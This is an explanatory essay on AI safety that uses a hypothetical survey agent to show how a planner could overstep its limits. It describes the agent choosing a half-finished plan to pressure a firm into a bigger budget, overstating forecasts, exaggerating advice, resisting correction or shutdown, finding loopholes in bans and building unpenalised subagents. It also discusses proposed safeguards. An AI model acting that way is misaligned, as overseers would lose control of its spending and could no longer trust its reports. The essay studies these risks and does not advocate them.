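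A planner can act on this incentive without lying or breaking a rule. Suppose it has two plans:

| | Value at $2,000 | Value at $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: a complete survey, with optional extras | $8,647 | $9,502 |
| Plan B: a larger survey, half finished at $2,000 | $5,000 | $9,502 |

Under plan A, the firm will refuse another $1,000, because it would get only $855 for it. Under plan B, the same $1,000 buys an improvement of $4,502, so the firm will very likely pay. If the planner thinks there is a 90% chance of this, plan B has an expected value of

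5,000 + 0.9 × 4,502 ≈ $9,052

which beats $8,647, so it chooses plan B. If the firm pays, it gets a report worth $9,502 for $3,000, which leaves it $145 worse off than under plan A. Each of the firm's decisions was sensible when it made it, and the agent never spent more than the limit in force at the time.

The firm could catch this by asking the planner at the start what each plan would deliver if the limit never changed. This only works if the planner answers accurately, and a planner that gains from plan B also gains from overstating what that plan would deliver at $2,000.

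### Making the planner indifferent

The incentive disappears if the planner ignores its own influence over the limit when choosing a plan. One way to do this is to score every plan as though the limit will stay at $2,000. Plan A then scores $8,647 and plan B $5,000, so the planner chooses plan A.

Drexler similarly suggests training AI systems that give advice to aim for the best results assuming their advice is accepted. A system that aims for the best actual results has a reason to make people accept its advice, by manipulation if necessary. Suppose a proposal is worth $1,000 if a firm accepts it, and the firm accepts an honest description 60% of the time and an exaggerated one 90% of the time. The honest description is worth $600 on average and the exaggerated one $900. But if developers score only the result once the firm has accepted, both descriptions score $1,000 and the system gains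 nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, examines a harder version of this problem. A corrigible AI system cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. An ordinary goal-seeking system has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of its current goal if someone changes that goal or turns it off. The paper examines a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the scoring so that the system scores equally well whether or not people press the off switch.

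For plan A, the method would subtract $855 from the score if the firm raised the limit to $3,000. If the firm cut the limit to $1,000, making the report worth $6,321, the method would add $2,325. The planner scores $8,647 in every case, so it has no reason to seek an increase or resist a cut.

But a planner that is indifferent to changes in the limit also has no reason to help the firm change it. It would not mention that another $300 could be well spent, and it would not act to keep the firm's system for changing limits working. It might also create subagents that lack the same indifference. The 2015 paper found problems like these, and none of the proposals it considered met all of its requirements.

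### Why a modest goal may not be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a small task may give a planner reason to seek more resources. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things, including survival and extra resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of agent would probably pursue them. Drexler traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who remarked in about 1990 that a computer whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could still benefit from converting everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

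"The best possible game" has no natural stopping point, whereas "at least 500 valid responses" seems to have one. Bostrom's answer is that a sensible agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. Suppose the survey agent has its 500 responses, is 99% sure that they are valid, and values success at $10,000. A further check that raises this to 99.9% improves its expected result by

0.009 × $10,000 = $90

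If the check costs $100, an agent that counts costs stops, but one that ignores them pays for this check and then for the next, so it can use unlimited resources even when its goal has a clear finish.

Drastic measures also carry risks. If an agent seized a data centre to recheck 500 survey responses, people would probably shut it down, which would threaten its goal far more than a miscounted response would. A modest goal therefore gives an agent a good reason to avoid conflict, but that reason weakens as the agent gets better at avoiding detection or winning the conflict.

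*The advantage of not being open-ended*, an online article, illustrates the other side with an old sermon about a woodcutter and a blunt axe. Whether the woodcutter should stop to sharpen it depends on how many trees there are to cut. If a better questionnaire tool costs $300 to build and saves $1 a response, it is worth building for 500 responses but not for 120. This supports Drexler's view that small tasks justify little investment in extra power. However, a more capable planner might build the same tool for $30, which would make it worth building even for 120 responses. The amount of power a small task justifies therefore depends on how much the planner must spend to get it.

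Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, shares some of Drexler's hopes for limited tasks. He contributed many of the AI entries in Arbital, an online reference work. Its entry *Task-directed AGI* describes a highly capable AI that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources, and that could ask its user questions along the way. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars.

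But a limited goal does not guarantee this. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* points out that every process inside the AI has to be limited as well. If one part tries to make its memory use as efficient as possible, that part has an open-ended goal even though the task does not. According to Yudkowsky in *Limited AGI*, greater power is useful in many places, and developers would have to deal with all of them. He also suggests preventing the planner from running certain searches, instead of hoping that they return harmless answers. For the survey agent, this would mean never looking for ways to get a larger budget, which is safer than looking for them and then rejecting the improper ones.

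### Loopholes and helpers

Suppose the firm forbids the mass email, but the planner still thinks that writing to past customers is the best way to get answers. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the next-best plan will often be the most similar plan that the ban does not cover. The planner might send text messages. If the firm forbids those too, the planner might pay the panel company to advertise to past customers, so that anybody it questions has signed up.

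The firm might be happy with the last of these, but the planner chose it because it scored well and avoided the ban, and gave no weight to the reason for the ban. A more capable planner will find more such plans, including some nobody at the firm would have thought to forbid. Listing permitted effects helps, but a planner can also stretch a permitted effect. For example, it could describe almost anything as "buying survey responses".

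Limits on a planner can also fail to bind the helpers it creates. Armstrong has shown how a helper, or subagent, could defeat some impact penalties, which lower an AI's score when its actions change the world too much. Suppose the penalty depends on how much the planner's own abilities change. The planner creates a helper that has no such penalty. The helper gains a great deal of power but keeps the planner's abilities as they were, so the measured impact is close to zero.

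Rules for dividing a budget among subagents prevent a planner from using a helper to spend beyond its budget, provided that the system recognises the helper as a subagent. The system might not do so if the planner persuades an outside company's agent to do the work. A planner has some reason to limit its helpers, since they might not share its aims. Arbital's *Limited AGI* suggests that almost any agent would want to build such limits into an imperfect subagent. But the planner would presumably choose limits that protected its own goal, and these might have nothing to do with the firm's mandate.

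### The proposed answers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. At each step, such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. It has no separate goal that a larger budget would serve, so it seeks one only if it expects the overseer to approve of its doing so. Predicting this approval is difficult. An agent that learned from real decisions on approval screens would learn that people often approve harmful requests. Drexler thinks that AI systems could learn what people approve of from sources such as books, news and court records. He expects this to be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but perhaps intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. The agent would also have an incentive to seek a larger budget if the overseer rated each action by its results, because a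 larger budget improves the results.

Mild optimisation means looking for a good plan without pushing for the best one. In a version Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the planner ranks the plans that a trusted but ordinary planner might produce and picks one at random from the best fraction, q. No plan is then more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it was under the ordinary planner. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of picking a disastrous plan is at most 1 in 100, whereas a planner that always picked the highest-scoring plan might pick a disastrous one every time.

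This guarantee depends on the ordinary plans being good. If one in five of them oversteps the mandate, as in some of the benchmark results, the formula gives a limit of 200% when q is 10%, which rules out nothing. The risk also builds up with repeated use, so a 1% chance of disaster per task becomes about 18% over 20 independent tasks. Arbital still lists mild optimisation as an open problem.

Impact penalties would make large plans unattractive to the planner, even useful ones. Arbital treats them as a cross between a limit on what an AI wants and a limit on what it can do. Besides the trouble with subagents, these penalties require someone to define impact. A survey that leads the firm to change its prices has a large effect on its customers, which is what the firm wanted. A penalty strict enough to stop every large side effect could also stop the report, so it has to distinguish intended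 effects from unintended ones. Drexler suggests that predictions of what people would consider important could help with this.

Separate roles are the most practical of these proposals, since firms can try them with existing models. But replanning undermines the separation. When the panel runs short, the agent that is buying responses either has to plan for itself or wait for the planning models and the firm to agree on something else. The more surprises there are, the more planning the buyer has to do, and the more it resembles the single agent that the arrangement was supposed to replace. (Separating the two also left more tasks unfinished in the benchmark described earlier.)

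davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 draft that he has since largely replaced, gives the agents that act very short time limits. He is fairly confident that time limits can stop capable agents from securing lasting control. If nothing after the tenth day counts towards the survey agent's score, it gains nothing from power it would hold on the eleventh. By the same logic, it would not mind promising vouchers that fall due in the following month. A time limit also does not stop it from trying to get a larger budget on the second day.

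### Planners that do not maximise a fixed goal

These arguments make different assumptions about the planner, and some of them would survive even if it had no lasting goal.

| Argument | What it assumes | If that is false |
|---|---|---|
| A modest goal can use unlimited resources | The planner maximises its chance of success and ignores the cost | It stops when the result is good enough |
| The planner will resist correction | It keeps one goal over time and tries to protect it | It treats a changed goal as its next instruction |
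| A higher limit is worth seeking | It values the result and considers its own influence over the limit | It makes the best plan for the limit it has |
| A banned plan returns in a similar form | It searches hard for the highest-scoring plan that the rules allow | It is less likely to find the loophole |
| Customers favour planners that ask for more | Nothing about its goals | Not applicable |

The first two arguments describe the most dangerous behaviour and require the strongest assumptions. The next two assume only that the planner tries hard to do well on its task, which is what customers pay for. The last is about how firms choose between planners, so it would apply even if the planners had no goals.

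In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts that the instrumental convergence argument is correct when its conditions hold, but objects that many people forget those conditions. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly argues, drawing on Dmitri Gallow's work, that even if power is useful for many goals, superintelligent agents won't necessarily pursue it, because that also depends on which goals they have and how consistently they act on them.

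There are two main reasons to think that capable planners will have lasting goals anyway. The first is that difficult work may require persistence. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that a mind could match humanity's achievements in science and engineering without some tenacity. Drexler could reply that an organisation can persist with a project for decades while each of its members does a limited job. But the page's argument covers tenacious institutions as well as individuals, and an institution made of AI models might develop goals that none of the individual models has.

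The second reason challenges Drexler's claim that development removes whatever does not help with the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. This AI has good reason to get developers to deploy it widely, because wide deployment will give it more influence over the number of paperclips later. If doing its assigned tasks well achieves that, training will favour it over a less diligent system. Drexler is right that thinking about paperclips takes some effort, but it is unclear whether training would select against such a small inefficiency.

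Nobody has settled whether training produces goals like these. The question matters a great deal for an AI system that runs a company for years, but much less for one that runs a ten-day survey. Even a planner that cared only about its report, and only until the tenth day, would choose the plan that is half finished at $2,000.
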